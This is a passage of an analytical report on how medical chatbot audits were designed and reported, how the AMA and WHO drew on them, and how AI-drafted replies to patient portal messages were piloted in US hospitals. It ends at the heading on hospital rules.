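Auditors sometimes test a slightly different system from the one the public uses. AI companies sell programmers direct access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which makes it easy to send hundreds of questions automatically and often lets auditors keep the model version constant. The consumer website may add standing instructions, safety filters and web search, which can make its answers better or worse.

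A current example is a test of seven chatbots that Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections of November 2026. McQue (2026) reported on it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of the answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

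Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers did some of their research through an API. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. That was the right check, but it was internal, and without the figures nobody else can tell how close the answers were.

Anthropic also said that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve how it handles requests for voting advice. Such a change would not normally reach an auditor who uses the API, so the company's objection is plausible in principle. But that doesn't show the website would have done much better on registration deadlines. Many of the 2023 auditors had the opposite problem. They used the website, which was the right product for a study of patients but gave them no control over the version.

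### What 21 acceptable answers out of 25 can show

Hardly any of the 137 studies Huo reviewed reported a power calculation, the usual way to work out how many questions a test needs (the table gives a total of three but lists five references). The consequences are easiest to see in the heart-advice audit by Sarraju's team, where 21 of 25 questions (84%) got appropriate answers.

If the team had used another 25 questions of the same kind, the score would probably have been somewhat different. A 95% confidence interval gives an idea of how different. One version that works well for small samples is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make a result of 21 out of 25 unsurprising. Let p be the observed share, n the number of questions and z the value 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The limits are then:

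(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When 21 of 25 answers are acceptable (84%), the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 65% to 94%. With 84 acceptable answers out of 100, it would narrow to about 76% to 90%. Sarraju's team asked each question three times, but this does not give the precision of 75 separate questions, because replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

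A rule-maker could conclude that the chatbot gave unacceptable answers to ordinary questions, and that the true rate for questions like these was probably between 6% and 35%. The chatbot would fail a hospital's limit of one bad answer in 20, but the result doesn't settle whether it would meet a limit of one in five. The rule-maker also couldn't confidently prefer this chatbot to a rival that gave 18 acceptable answers out of 25 (72%), because the rival's interval, about 52% to 86%, would overlap with this chatbot's interval for acceptable answers.

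The interval also accounts only for sampling error, and a larger sample would not resolve the other doubts about the score. The formula assumes that the 25 questions are a random sample of what patients ask, but clinicians chose them. It treats the grader's verdicts as correct, and if a second clinician had rejected two more answers, the score would have been 76%. The interval also describes ChatGPT as it was in December 2022.

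In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) addressed the choice of questions more directly by testing 35 models on all 142 public recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening and prevention. Because they used the complete set, they could not pick easy or hard topics, though they still had to decide how to word the prompts.

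Pooling many small audits only works if they measure the same thing. The graders in Yang, Ko and Woo's 71 studies used scales of three to twelve points, and often scoring systems the researchers had devised themselves. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) covers 247 studies, and its reviewers had to summarise the results separately for each family of measures.

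Different reviews can also count the same evidence. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, Yarar, Addis and colleagues (2026) examined 42 systematic reviews that reported concerns about LLMs among health professionals and researchers. They rated the reviews very poor in quality and could not determine how much the underlying studies overlapped. A rule-maker who finds several reviews in agreement may therefore be relying on many of the same audits each time.

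### What a weak study can still prove

Most of these criticisms concern error rates. Many early auditors could reasonably have made the more modest claim that a chatbot people were already using could make a serious error, which one example is enough to prove. The answer on oral antibiotics for MRSA in Goodman's audit would still have been wrong with a larger sample or a blinded panel, and any pharmacist could check it.

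The same logic applies to recent studies. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (2026) put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common vaginal condition, to five public chatbots. It detected no overall difference in safety between them, and its confidence intervals were wide. But all five chatbots produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content, and the wide intervals don't affect that finding.

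The other main defence of the audits is their speed. People could ask ChatGPT about their health from the day it came out, but a trial with real patients might have taken years to approve, run and publish, and the model would probably have been obsolete by then. With a 25-question test, researchers could warn people much sooner. They could also be more specific than OpenAI was in its own general warning. Chen's team, for example, warned about wrong cancer treatments mixed in with right ones.

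This defence is limited because an example proves that harm is possible but doesn't show how common it is. A few bad answers are good grounds for a public warning, for a duty to check what the chatbot writes, or for waiting until there is better evidence. But they are weak evidence that the chatbot is worse than whatever patients would use instead, since doctors and textbooks make mistakes too. Approval requires more evidence because it depends on how rare bad answers are, which a small set of good answers can't establish. The early audits were therefore reasonable evidence for the cautious advice that most of the auditors gave, but weak evidence for any numerical threshold.

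Haste also doesn't excuse the missing details, since recording a date takes little time. Of the 137 studies Huo reviewed, 93 published their prompts in full and 65 published all the replies. Other researchers can regrade those 65 sets of replies and try the 93 sets of prompts on newer models. The remaining studies are much harder to reuse.

### Reporting guidelines

The main attempt to fix these weaknesses is the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a reporting guideline that lists what a study must state so that readers can judge and repeat it. Huo's review was an early step towards it. The organisers announced the project in December 2023, and the CHART Collaborative (2025) published the guideline as *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* on 1 August 2025.

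The organisers drew up 120 candidate items from the review. They invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, AI researchers, journal editors and patients, to rate the items in an online survey, and 531 took part in both rounds. Participants could see the first-round results and comments before the second round. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, then settled the list in three four-hour meetings on Zoom. Researchers tried out the draft on published studies and suggested minor changes. The finished checklist has 12 items and 39 sub-items, several of which address gaps that Huo's team had counted.

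| Detail | Studies that gave it, out of 137 | What CHART asks authors to state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1 in full; 59 gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Name, version, and date of release or last update |
| Time of the test | 54 | Day, month and year, with city and country |
| Prompts | 93 in full | All prompts, their sources and how the team developed them |
| Replies | 65 in full | All replies |
| Blinding | 16 | Whether graders knew which chatbot they were grading |
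| Sample size | 3 with a power calculation | How the team decided on the size |
| Repeated prompts | 3 as a check before publication | Any test of whether replies were reproducible |

CHART also recommends that researchers report whether they reached the chatbot through a website or an API. It recommends that they define the standard for a good answer, describe how wrong answers differed from it, and report their assessment of harmful, biased or misleading replies. It doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time.

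Most of these items require authors to disclose a method, not to improve it. A team can comply by writing that its graders were not blinded and that it chose 25 questions for convenience. The CHART Collaborative acknowledges this, calling CHART a reporting guideline rather than a tool for appraising quality, and hopes it will indirectly make studies more rigorous. That may happen, since few researchers like to report a weak method. The group also planned to check for important developments every six months until 2026, because it expected changes in the technology to make parts of the checklist outdated.

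A second guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, came out in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. It extends an older checklist for studies of medical prediction models and covers a wider range of LLM uses, such as summarising patients' records. It has 19 main items, and some of its requirements apply only to certain kinds of study.

Nobody seems to have counted how many authors comply with either guideline, so the evidence consists of individual papers. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026) supplied a completed CHART checklist and warned readers not to treat its results as permanent rankings. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* (2026) disclosed its use of an API and recorded the versions and dates. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) also followed CHART, but noted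 that completing the checklist did not validate its method of evaluating the replies. Authors who mention CHART are the most likely to follow it, so these papers are weak evidence of what other authors do.

An audit can report a doubtful design well. For *Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns* (2025), two examiners in Kiel and Göttingen tested chatbots on questions about the side effects of treatment for head and neck cancer. The paper reports the test dates, how the chatbots were accessed, and that the examiners were not blinded. It also explains that the team had no list of the questions patients ask most often, so they asked ChatGPT and Gemini to supply them, then put the 40 questions to eight LLMs. Because the paper discloses this, readers can see that real patients may not ask these questions, and can discount the scores accordingly.

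## What medical associations and the WHO took from the audits

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) both wrote at length about chatbots in 2023 and 2024. Their two most detailed texts, WHO's guidance of January 2024 and a report that the AMA's board presented to its delegates in June 2024, cite one medical audit of a chatbot between them. WHO cites it for a favourable result.

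### The American Medical Association

The delegates' vote of June 2023 became policy H-480.935, "Assessing the Potentially Dangerous Intersection Between AI and Misinformation", which grew out of a proposal called Resolution 247. The delegates asked the association to study the benefits and "unforeseen consequences" of LLMs and other AI-generated medical advice, to propose state and federal regulations, and to report back in a year. None of this repeats a finding from an audit. Resolutions usually open with a list of reasons that does not become policy, so an audit mentioned there would have dropped out of the adopted text. But the board later explained the vote in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024), and traced it to the interest that followed "the arrival of OpenAI's ChatGPT" and similar systems. (The AMA says "augmented" instead of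 "artificial" to stress that AI should assist doctors.)

In November 2023 the delegates considered another proposal, Resolution 206, which asked the AMA to encourage doctors to educate patients and policymakers about the benefits and risks of consulting LLMs on health policy and "scope of practice". Scope of practice, meaning which kinds of work each health profession may do, is an old political concern of doctors' associations, and the main medical audits of 2023 had not tested chatbots on it. The delegates referred the proposal to the board, which was already working on the June request.

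The board also approved a set of advocacy principles that month, drafted by the AMA's Council on Legislation. They mainly covered government oversight, disclosure, liability, data privacy and security, and insurers' use of AI. Accuracy had no heading of its own. These principles became the framework for the board's answer to the delegates, Report 15 of June 2024.

In Report 15, the board warns that chatbots "could provide inaccurate, misleading, or unreliable information" but gives no source for the warning. None of the report's 11 endnotes cites a chatbot audit. Five cite news articles, two cite the AMA's own surveys, one cites a government presentation and two are explanatory notes. The other cites the only research paper, a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues that found racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' care. The study resembles an audit because outsiders tested a tool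 already in use, but the tool was not a chatbot.

Most of the endnotes concern privacy, security or insurers. For example, the board cites reporting by the news organisation ProPublica that the insurer Cigna's tools denied 300,000 claims in two months, after an average review of 1.2 seconds. So the AMA supplied evidence when it accused someone, but apparently thought that chatbot errors needed no proof. The board even wanted insurers to cite peer-reviewed studies of the accuracy of their automated systems, but did not hold its own warning about chatbots to that standard.

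Some of the board's recommendations resemble the auditors' advice. The board told doctors to be ready to counsel patients on the limits of AI-driven medical advice, much as Chen's cancer team had in August 2023. But this recommendation can't have originated with the cancer audit, because the AMA's 2018 policy already encouraged educating patients and doctors about "the promise and limitations of health care AI".

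The delegates discussed Report 15 in June 2024, and the finished policy came out that November in a revised version of the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. The board wrote that the revision reflected comments at the June meeting. It put a little more emphasis on accuracy in the new version. In June the board wanted LLMs and other generative AI to be "ethical, equitable, responsible, and transparent", and in November it added "accurate" to the same sentence.

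The board also added that the risks of chatbots fabricating content "are well known", and that because LLMs keep evolving, they might answer the same set of facts differently from one day, week, month or year to the next. It gave no source for either point there. The second point is the closest match to an audit finding anywhere in the AMA's texts. Outsiders, notably Chen, Zaharia and Zou, had found that the product itself changed over months.

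Even so, the match is fairly weak evidence of influence. By late 2024 many doctors had used several versions of ChatGPT and could have noticed the changes themselves. The board's explanation also leaves out that answers can vary without any change in the model, as Yaneva's team had found. Someone working closely from the audits would probably have included this. Both versions also call ChatGPT "open-source", which it has never been, even though the AMA had consulted specialty societies and outside experts on the principles behind them.

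### WHO's warning of May 2023

WHO reacted slightly earlier than the AMA. On 16 May 2023, WHO (2023) called for caution with LLMs and asked for clear evidence of benefit before their widespread use in routine health care. In a statement that named no study, it warned that their answers can look authoritative yet "may be completely incorrect or contain serious errors, especially for health-related responses".

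The audits could have influenced the warning, because Sarraju, Kung and Ayers had all published theirs by then. However, the first half of the warning nearly repeats the one OpenAI gave on the day it released ChatGPT. The second half goes further and seems to imply that chatbots do worse on health than on other subjects. None of those three audits could have shown this, because all their questions were medical. WHO may have meant only that errors about health matter more, which is clear without an audit.

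The statement also referred readers to six principles that WHO had published in 2021, such as protecting autonomy and ensuring transparency. WHO wrote them before ChatGPT was released and did not change them in response to it.

### The references in WHO's 2024 guidance

The January 2024 guidance is a better place to look for influence, because WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) has 169 numbered references. The first 57 cover the introduction and most of the discussion of clinical care and patients' own use of AI, where medical audits would be most relevant. They divide roughly as follows:

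| Kind of source | Number out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Newspaper, magazine and news-website articles, including opinion pieces | 29 |
| Academic papers, including reviews, commentaries and preprints | 17 |
| Company pages, blog posts, an open letter and reports by organisations | 11 |

Only one of the 57 references is a medical audit of a chatbot, the comparison by Ayers and colleagues of chatbot and physician answers. The remaining 112 references, many of which are news items, company pages and commentaries on law and policy, include no medical chatbot audits. The 57 also include two audits on other subjects. In one, outsiders tested whether GPT-3, an older model, could inform or mislead people better than human writers. In the other, researchers found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice that still influenced users.

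The WHO used the Ayers audit as evidence that LLMs showed promise. It described US health systems that were trying out LLMs to draft replies to patients, and noted that the drafts needed heavy editing. It added that evaluators in the audit had nevertheless preferred the chatbot's answers to doctors' answers in nearly 80% of cases.

For the risk of false answers in clinical care, WHO relied on other kinds of sources, including two *New York Times* articles, a 2021 conference paper on the dangers of large language models and commentaries in medical journals. It did not cite Sarraju's heart-advice audit, Chen's cancer audit or Goodman's audit of physicians' questions, although all three had found errors in medical answers and had appeared before WHO finished its text.

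The WHO guidance does include one error rate, citing "one study" that found LLMs hallucinated between 3% and 27% of the time when they summarised a simple set of facts. The reference, number 35, is to a *New York Times* article of 6 November 2023 about tests by Vectara, a start-up that had compared several companies' systems. The two percentages were the lowest and highest rates among those systems, but a reader could easily take them for the range of a single system. The test also involved summarising a supplied text, not answering medical questions, so a health ministry can't use it to estimate how often a chatbot gets a treatment wrong. The cancer audit, despite its limits, would have been more relevant.

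WHO also cites the exam results indirectly. It states that several models had passed the US medical licensing exam, citing a Substack newsletter post by the cardiologist Eric Topol, but objects that passing a written test is different from providing safe care. Kung's team had tested only ChatGPT, so the claim about "several" models must rest at least partly on other tests. By 2023, developers were also publishing their own exam scores.

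The first 57 references include three tests or accounts of tests by outsiders and at least four by the developers themselves. WHO took some of its warnings from developers. It quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 still produced "biased and unreliable content", and a paper by Google researchers on how much more work a medical question-answering model would need before doctors and patients could use it. Companies have commercial reasons to play down faults, so an admission from one is persuasive evidence that the fault exists. But relying on such admissions leaves the company to decide which faults to test for.

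WHO also wrote that these models' outputs "may change over time", and gave this as one reason risks would appear during use even if developers had followed the rules. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had reported such changes in July 2023, but their paper is not among the 169 references.

The guidance nevertheless recommends that governments require independent audits and impact assessments after a model's release. WHO thus accepted auditing as a method but made little use of the audits doctors had already done. It also wrote that LLMs might be right most of the time and still not be accurate enough to justify the cost of developing and safely introducing them, but it didn't say how accurate they would need to be.

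Much of the WHO text concerns matters that no question-and-answer test would reveal, such as the power of large technology companies, working conditions for people who label data, and the water that data centres use. News coverage reflected this wider emphasis. *Medical AI could be 'dangerous' for poorer nations, WHO warns* (Adam, 2024) led with the danger to people in lower-income countries. WHO's example was a model that gives a low-income country's health ministry a treatment plan suited to a rich country. The 2023 audits provide little evidence about this risk because Kung's team used a US exam and Chen's team used US cancer guidelines. A chatbot could have scored perfectly on both and still given the ministry an unsuitable plan.

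WHO promised to update the guidance as the technology changed. In May 2026 its overview page, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, still listed the guidance under its original title. In September 2026 WHO published a separate report on the ethics review of health research that involves AI, addressed to researchers, ethics committees, regulators and funders, among others (WHO, 2026). That report covers how to conduct and supervise such research, and it may well apply to future audits.

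### Why the associations cited so few audits

Both organisations already had policies on AI. The AMA adopted its first in 2018 and added to it in 2019, covering clinical validation, risk-based oversight and liability. Its board described the new principles as building on those policies. WHO's experts similarly applied its 2021 principles to a new kind of product. An organisation that works this way checks whether a new product raises concerns it already has, which it can do without knowing any error rate.

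According to the methods annex to WHO's guidance, twenty experts met every two weeks for about four months. They first mapped the likely uses, benefits and risks themselves, then supplemented this with a literature search, and they reached their recommendations by consensus. A reference in a text written this way is more likely to illustrate a point than to have suggested it. For example, WHO had already warned about false answers in May 2023 when it consulted the newspaper article containing the hallucination figure on 7 November.

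WHO also searched the literature early, consulting most of its online sources between late May and July 2023, before the cancer audit and the journal version of Goodman's paper appeared. This timing is only a partial excuse, because Sarraju's and Kung's papers had been out since February and WHO kept adding references until at least 15 December.

Liability probably mattered more to the AMA. Its board called it one of doctors' most serious concerns about using AI, and was fighting a federal proposal to make doctors liable for relying on discriminatory algorithms. The board wanted liability to fall on whoever was best placed to know and reduce the risks. For instance, it wanted developers of systems that diagnose or treat patients autonomously to accept liability and carry suitable insurance. That argument relied only on the fact that chatbots can be wrong, whether in 5% or 30% of answers.

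The board also wanted to protect doctors who "do not know or have reason to know" of concerns about a product's quality and safety. A published audit might give a doctor such a reason, so an association that listed the audits for its members could weaken their defence in court. The AMA had little incentive to include the audits, though there is no evidence that it left them out on purpose.

Drafting by committee is a weaker explanation. The AMA's text went through a legislative council, several of its business units, specialty societies and outside experts before the board presented it, and WHO wanted recommendations that would work in many legal systems. These constraints favour general statements over findings about one version of one chatbot. But they didn't stop WHO from including 169 references, and they don't explain why so many of those are to the press.

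### Did the audits still set the agenda?

An audit could have influenced these texts without appearing in them. The doctors on the committees presumably read medical journals, or at least news stories about them, and the audits may have convinced them that chatbot errors were a medical problem. This would fit Weiss's idea that research gradually changes how people think. If it happened, one would also expect remarks like the AMA's that the risks of fabrication "are well known", because people rarely cite a source for what everyone knows.

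Most of the passages that resemble an audit's finding have another plausible source. Medical associations and the WHO could have made the same remarks about hallucinations after learning of them from OpenAI, newspapers or their own use of ChatGPT.

| Text | Passage that resembles an audit's finding | Grade | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, May 2023 | Plausible answers may contain serious errors | Matched without citation | OpenAI's warning at release |
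| AMA policy H-480.935, June 2023 | None | No trace in the policy or the board's account of it | The arrival of ChatGPT |
| WHO, January 2024 | Evaluators preferred chatbot answers to doctors' | Cited (Ayers and colleagues) | None |
| WHO, January 2024 | Hallucination rates of 3% to 27% | Cited second-hand, through a newspaper | None for the figures |
| WHO, January 2024 | Models have passed the licensing exam | Cited second-hand at most, through a newsletter | Developers' own tests |
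| WHO, January 2024 | Outputs may change over time | Matched without citation | Users' experience |
| AMA Report 15, June 2024 | Chatbots may give inaccurate or misleading information | Matched without citation | OpenAI's warning; news reports |
| AMA, November 2024 | Answers to the same facts may change over weeks or months | Matched without citation | Users' experience |

If the audits had set the agenda, the texts should contain some of the audits' more distinctive findings. One such finding, from Chen's team, was that a question's wording affected the treatment advice a chatbot gave. WHO lists inconsistent responses to different prompts as a risk, but in the row of its summary table on clerical and administrative tasks. In Report 15, the AMA's board advised doctors to consider whether developers had disclosed how they validated a product, but it didn't ask for tests that repeated questions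 or varied their wording.

The two organisations' choice of subjects also suggests that the audits had little influence. The AMA was already concerned about liability, insurers' algorithms and professional boundaries, and WHO's concerns about equity and corporate power dated from its earlier work on AI. Without the audits, WHO would have lacked a favourable sentence about chatbot replies and a few figures, and the AMA might have been slower to add the word "accurate". Both would very probably still have warned that chatbots make mistakes.

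## AI-drafted replies to patients and hospital policy

The comparison of physician and chatbot answers that WHO cited in 2024 is also the early audit most closely linked to a change in hospital practice. Ayers and colleagues published it in April 2023, when several US health systems were starting to use an OpenAI model to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website attached to their medical record. The number of portal messages had grown 1.6-fold with the pandemic, and each message added 2.3 minutes of work for the clinician.

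### 195 questions from Reddit

The team took its questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can post a medical question there, and moderators verify the credentials of the health professionals who answer. The researchers randomly drew 195 exchanges from October 2022, each with a question and a verified physician's answer. On 22 and 23 December they pasted each question into a new ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) session and saved the reply. They had aimed for 200 exchanges based on a power calculation, which hardly any other early auditors made.

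Five of the paper's authors, all licensed health professionals, graded the replies, three to each question. They saw the two replies in random order, labelled only 1 and 2, without giveaway phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Each grader chose the better reply, then rated both for quality of information, from very poor to very good, and for empathy or bedside manner, from not empathetic to very empathetic. The team converted these ratings to a 1-to-5 scale and averaged the three graders' scores.

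| Measure | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, out of 585 ratings | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Mean quality (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Mean empathy (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length | 211 words | 52 words |

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 75.0% to 81.8% for the preference, which widens to about 72% to 84% if each question counts only once. The graders clearly preferred the chatbot's replies, so the debate has been about why.

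### Objections to the comparison

Several objections appeared on the day of publication in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, a collection of comments for journalists. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute pointed out that forum replies differ greatly from the advice clinicians give in practice. James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, noted that the doctors knew their answers were public and, in the published examples, did not try to be empathetic. Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) added in a letter to the journal, *Machine-Made Empathy?*, that the results might have been closer if the team had told the chatbot to answer like a Reddit user.

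Davenport also doubted the blinding, because length and style "surely made it obvious" which reply was the chatbot's. A later study of advice about medicines, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, supports him, as its three evaluators recognised 98.6% to 100% of the chatbot's replies. The physicians in that study did better than ChatGPT.

Ayers and colleagues had tried to account for the length of replies. When they counted only physician replies longer than the median, the graders still preferred the chatbot 71.4% of the time, and for the longest quarter the figure was 62.0%. But the longest quarter of physician replies started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's replies ran to at least 168, so even this comparison set mostly short replies against long ones. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (2024), an unrelated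 team, Chen, Parsa and colleagues, controlled for length with 200 questions about cancer, and their physician graders still rated the chatbot's replies higher. Length probably explains only some of the preference.

The accuracy of the replies is a more serious problem. Nobody could check them against the patients' records, and the graders did not rate accuracy or invented information separately. One person asked about a swallowed toothpick. The physician wrote that it had probably reached the intestines, while ChatGPT wrote that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" it had passed through the digestive system. Davenport considered the physician's answer more accurate, but all three graders preferred the chatbot's. For a question about a head injury, the graders gave the physician's reply a higher quality score (4.67 against 4.33), but again all preferred the chatbot's, which they found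 far more empathetic. A later review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, notes that higher empathy ratings have sometimes come with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

The authors had answered or conceded much of this in the paper. They used Reddit because ChatGPT did not comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and because removing personal details from real messages might have changed the questions. Public data would also let others repeat the test. They acknowledged that they had graded the replies themselves, that nobody had validated their scales, and that graders might have mistaken length for empathy. They recommended only that researchers study chatbots as a source of drafts for clinicians to edit, preferably in randomised trials.

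Later studies have reproduced the preference for chatbot replies. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, members of the public also rated the chatbot's forum replies better and more empathic than the physicians'. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports a similar result for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on empathy. Like the original, both studies used physicians' replies from an online forum, so they share its limitation.

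### Which came first, the audit or the product

Microsoft (2023) announced on 17 April 2023, eleven days before the audit appeared, that it would build OpenAI's models into the records software of Epic, a major supplier to US hospitals. UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were already starting to deploy a feature that drafted replies to patients, so the published audit cannot have prompted it.

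The idea was also fairly obvious by then. Sara Murray, a physician at UCSF Health, had told a webinar in February that the quickest route to LLMs in health care was probably for a company like Epic to work with one like Microsoft (Healthcare Innovation, *Epic, Microsoft Partner on Generative AI-Powered Solutions*, 2023). Nov, Singh and Mann had surveyed people in January about ChatGPT's replies to ten questions from real patient records (*Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, 2023).

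The companies justified the product mainly on financial grounds. In their April announcement, they mentioned staff shortages, rising labour costs and the fact that about half of US hospitals had finished 2022 with negative margins. They cited consultancies, a hospital association and the trade press, but no chatbot audit. When the companies expanded the partnership in August, Microsoft again stressed administrative costs and efficiency, although Ayers and colleagues had by then published a favourable result that it could have quoted.

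The audit's results could still have had influence before they were published. Christopher Longhurst, who co-wrote the audit, was chief medical officer of UC San Diego Health, and ChatGPT had written the replies in December. He may have known how well they scored before his hospital joined the pilot. Neither the announcement nor the papers show that any such knowledge affected the decision, and it would hardly explain why Epic built the feature or why the other two health systems adopted it.

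The audit became part of the case for AI-drafted replies, and researchers at Stanford and San Diego cited it when they reported on their pilots. In Weiss's terms, this looks most like using research to support a decision already made. Health systems that joined later may have given the audit more weight. It was also only indirect evidence for Epic's feature, because the feature used GPT-4 and information from the patient's record, while the audit had tested GPT-3.5 on questions from strangers.

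The audit was still being cited long after it was published. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* bases its recommendation for a small supervised trial of AI-drafted replies on it. The review also states that, in the evidence it examined, nobody had evaluated drafting in clinical use, although Stanford and San Diego had published such evaluations in 2024.

### The pilots at Stanford and San Diego

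*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 Stanford clinicians in primary care and digestive medicine for five weeks in July and August 2023, and compared the results with the previous five weeks. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each eligible message, and GPT-4 drafted a reply from it, some details of the patient's record and the last clinic note. Clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank reply. The hospital excluded messages that were not in English, had attachments or were sent on the patient's behalf.

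On average, clinicians used the draft for 20% of the replies that had one. The rate varied from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists. The average time to read and answer a message rose by 11.8 seconds from more than four minutes, a change that could easily have been due to chance.

Among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, average task load nevertheless fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and average work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Garcia and colleagues suggested that editing may be less tiring than writing even if it takes as long. That is possible, but the average clinician in the pilot used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks, which seems too few to explain such a large improvement. Without a control group, the researchers could not separate the effect of the drafts from the effects of the tool's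 novelty or anything else that changed that summer.

The San Diego pilot did have a control group. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, recruited 52 primary care physicians and randomly assigned 25 to receive the drafts immediately and 27 to receive them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments, who had not volunteered, worked without drafts. The team measured time using the record system's log of each user's actions and examined 10,679 replies.

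Access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), but the extra time was small in practice, with the median in the first group rising from 26 to 31 seconds. Time spent replying fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.6% decrease to a 6.2% increase, so there may have been no saving. Replies became 17.9% longer. The team had designed the study to detect a 20% saving in time but did not find one.

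The doctors in San Diego disagreed about whether the drafts were useful. Some liked starting from a kindly worded draft, while others found the messages "too nice and wordy". One complained that the drafts always recommended an appointment, when many patients at the clinic needed urgent help.

The researchers in both pilots did not ask patients to rate the replies, so they did not test the finding that had made the audit famous. They also did not compare the accuracy of replies written with and without drafts. Garcia and colleagues reported no adverse safety signals, but a five-week study that mainly measured use, time and workload would probably miss uncommon errors.

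### The risk in a draft that nobody edits

Some of the researchers behind the 2023 cancer treatment audit, including Danielle Bitterman, studied safety more directly in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote 100 descriptions of cancer patients, each with a question about symptoms, and an oncologist edited them for realism. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each question. Six radiation oncologists first answered 26 of the questions themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

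The oncologists also assessed the risk of sending the drafts unedited. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Two oncologists assessed 56 of the drafts, so these are percentages of assessments rather than of drafts. In most of the harmful cases, GPT-4 had misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the situation was.

The patients were fictional and all had cancer, so the 7.1% figure does not apply to an ordinary clinic, where many messages are about refills and paperwork. The study still gives a specific reason for having a clinician read each draft. The oncologists felt that the drafts made them more efficient in 76.9% of cases, but the team did not time their work.

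### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found that clinicians still use few of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, almost the same share as at Stanford. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital refined its prompts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had extra text to look at for no benefit.

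Evidence on whether AI drafts save time is mixed. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports research at New York University in which a draft cut response time by about 20 seconds, but reviewing and editing could cancel the gain. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. The Dartmouth study compared AI-generated replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Its finding on time appears to be an estimate based on the texts, so the New York result, which is about actual response times, is better evidence on speed.

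*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In real-world pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt the drafts lightened their work.

Newer models may change this. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate three replies to each of 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while those from two systems managed by the institution averaged 4.27 (GPT-4.1) and 4.39 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The clinicians also thought the institution's drafts would need less editing. The drafts differed mainly in completeness and empathy,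 and less in correctness. The researchers selected the messages and did not time any editing, but a hospital that judges AI drafting by Epic's version alone could easily underestimate what a different setup might offer. Cao and colleagues still concluded that a human should review every reply, partly because the clinical recommendations occasionally raised concerns.

### What hospitals wrote into their rules

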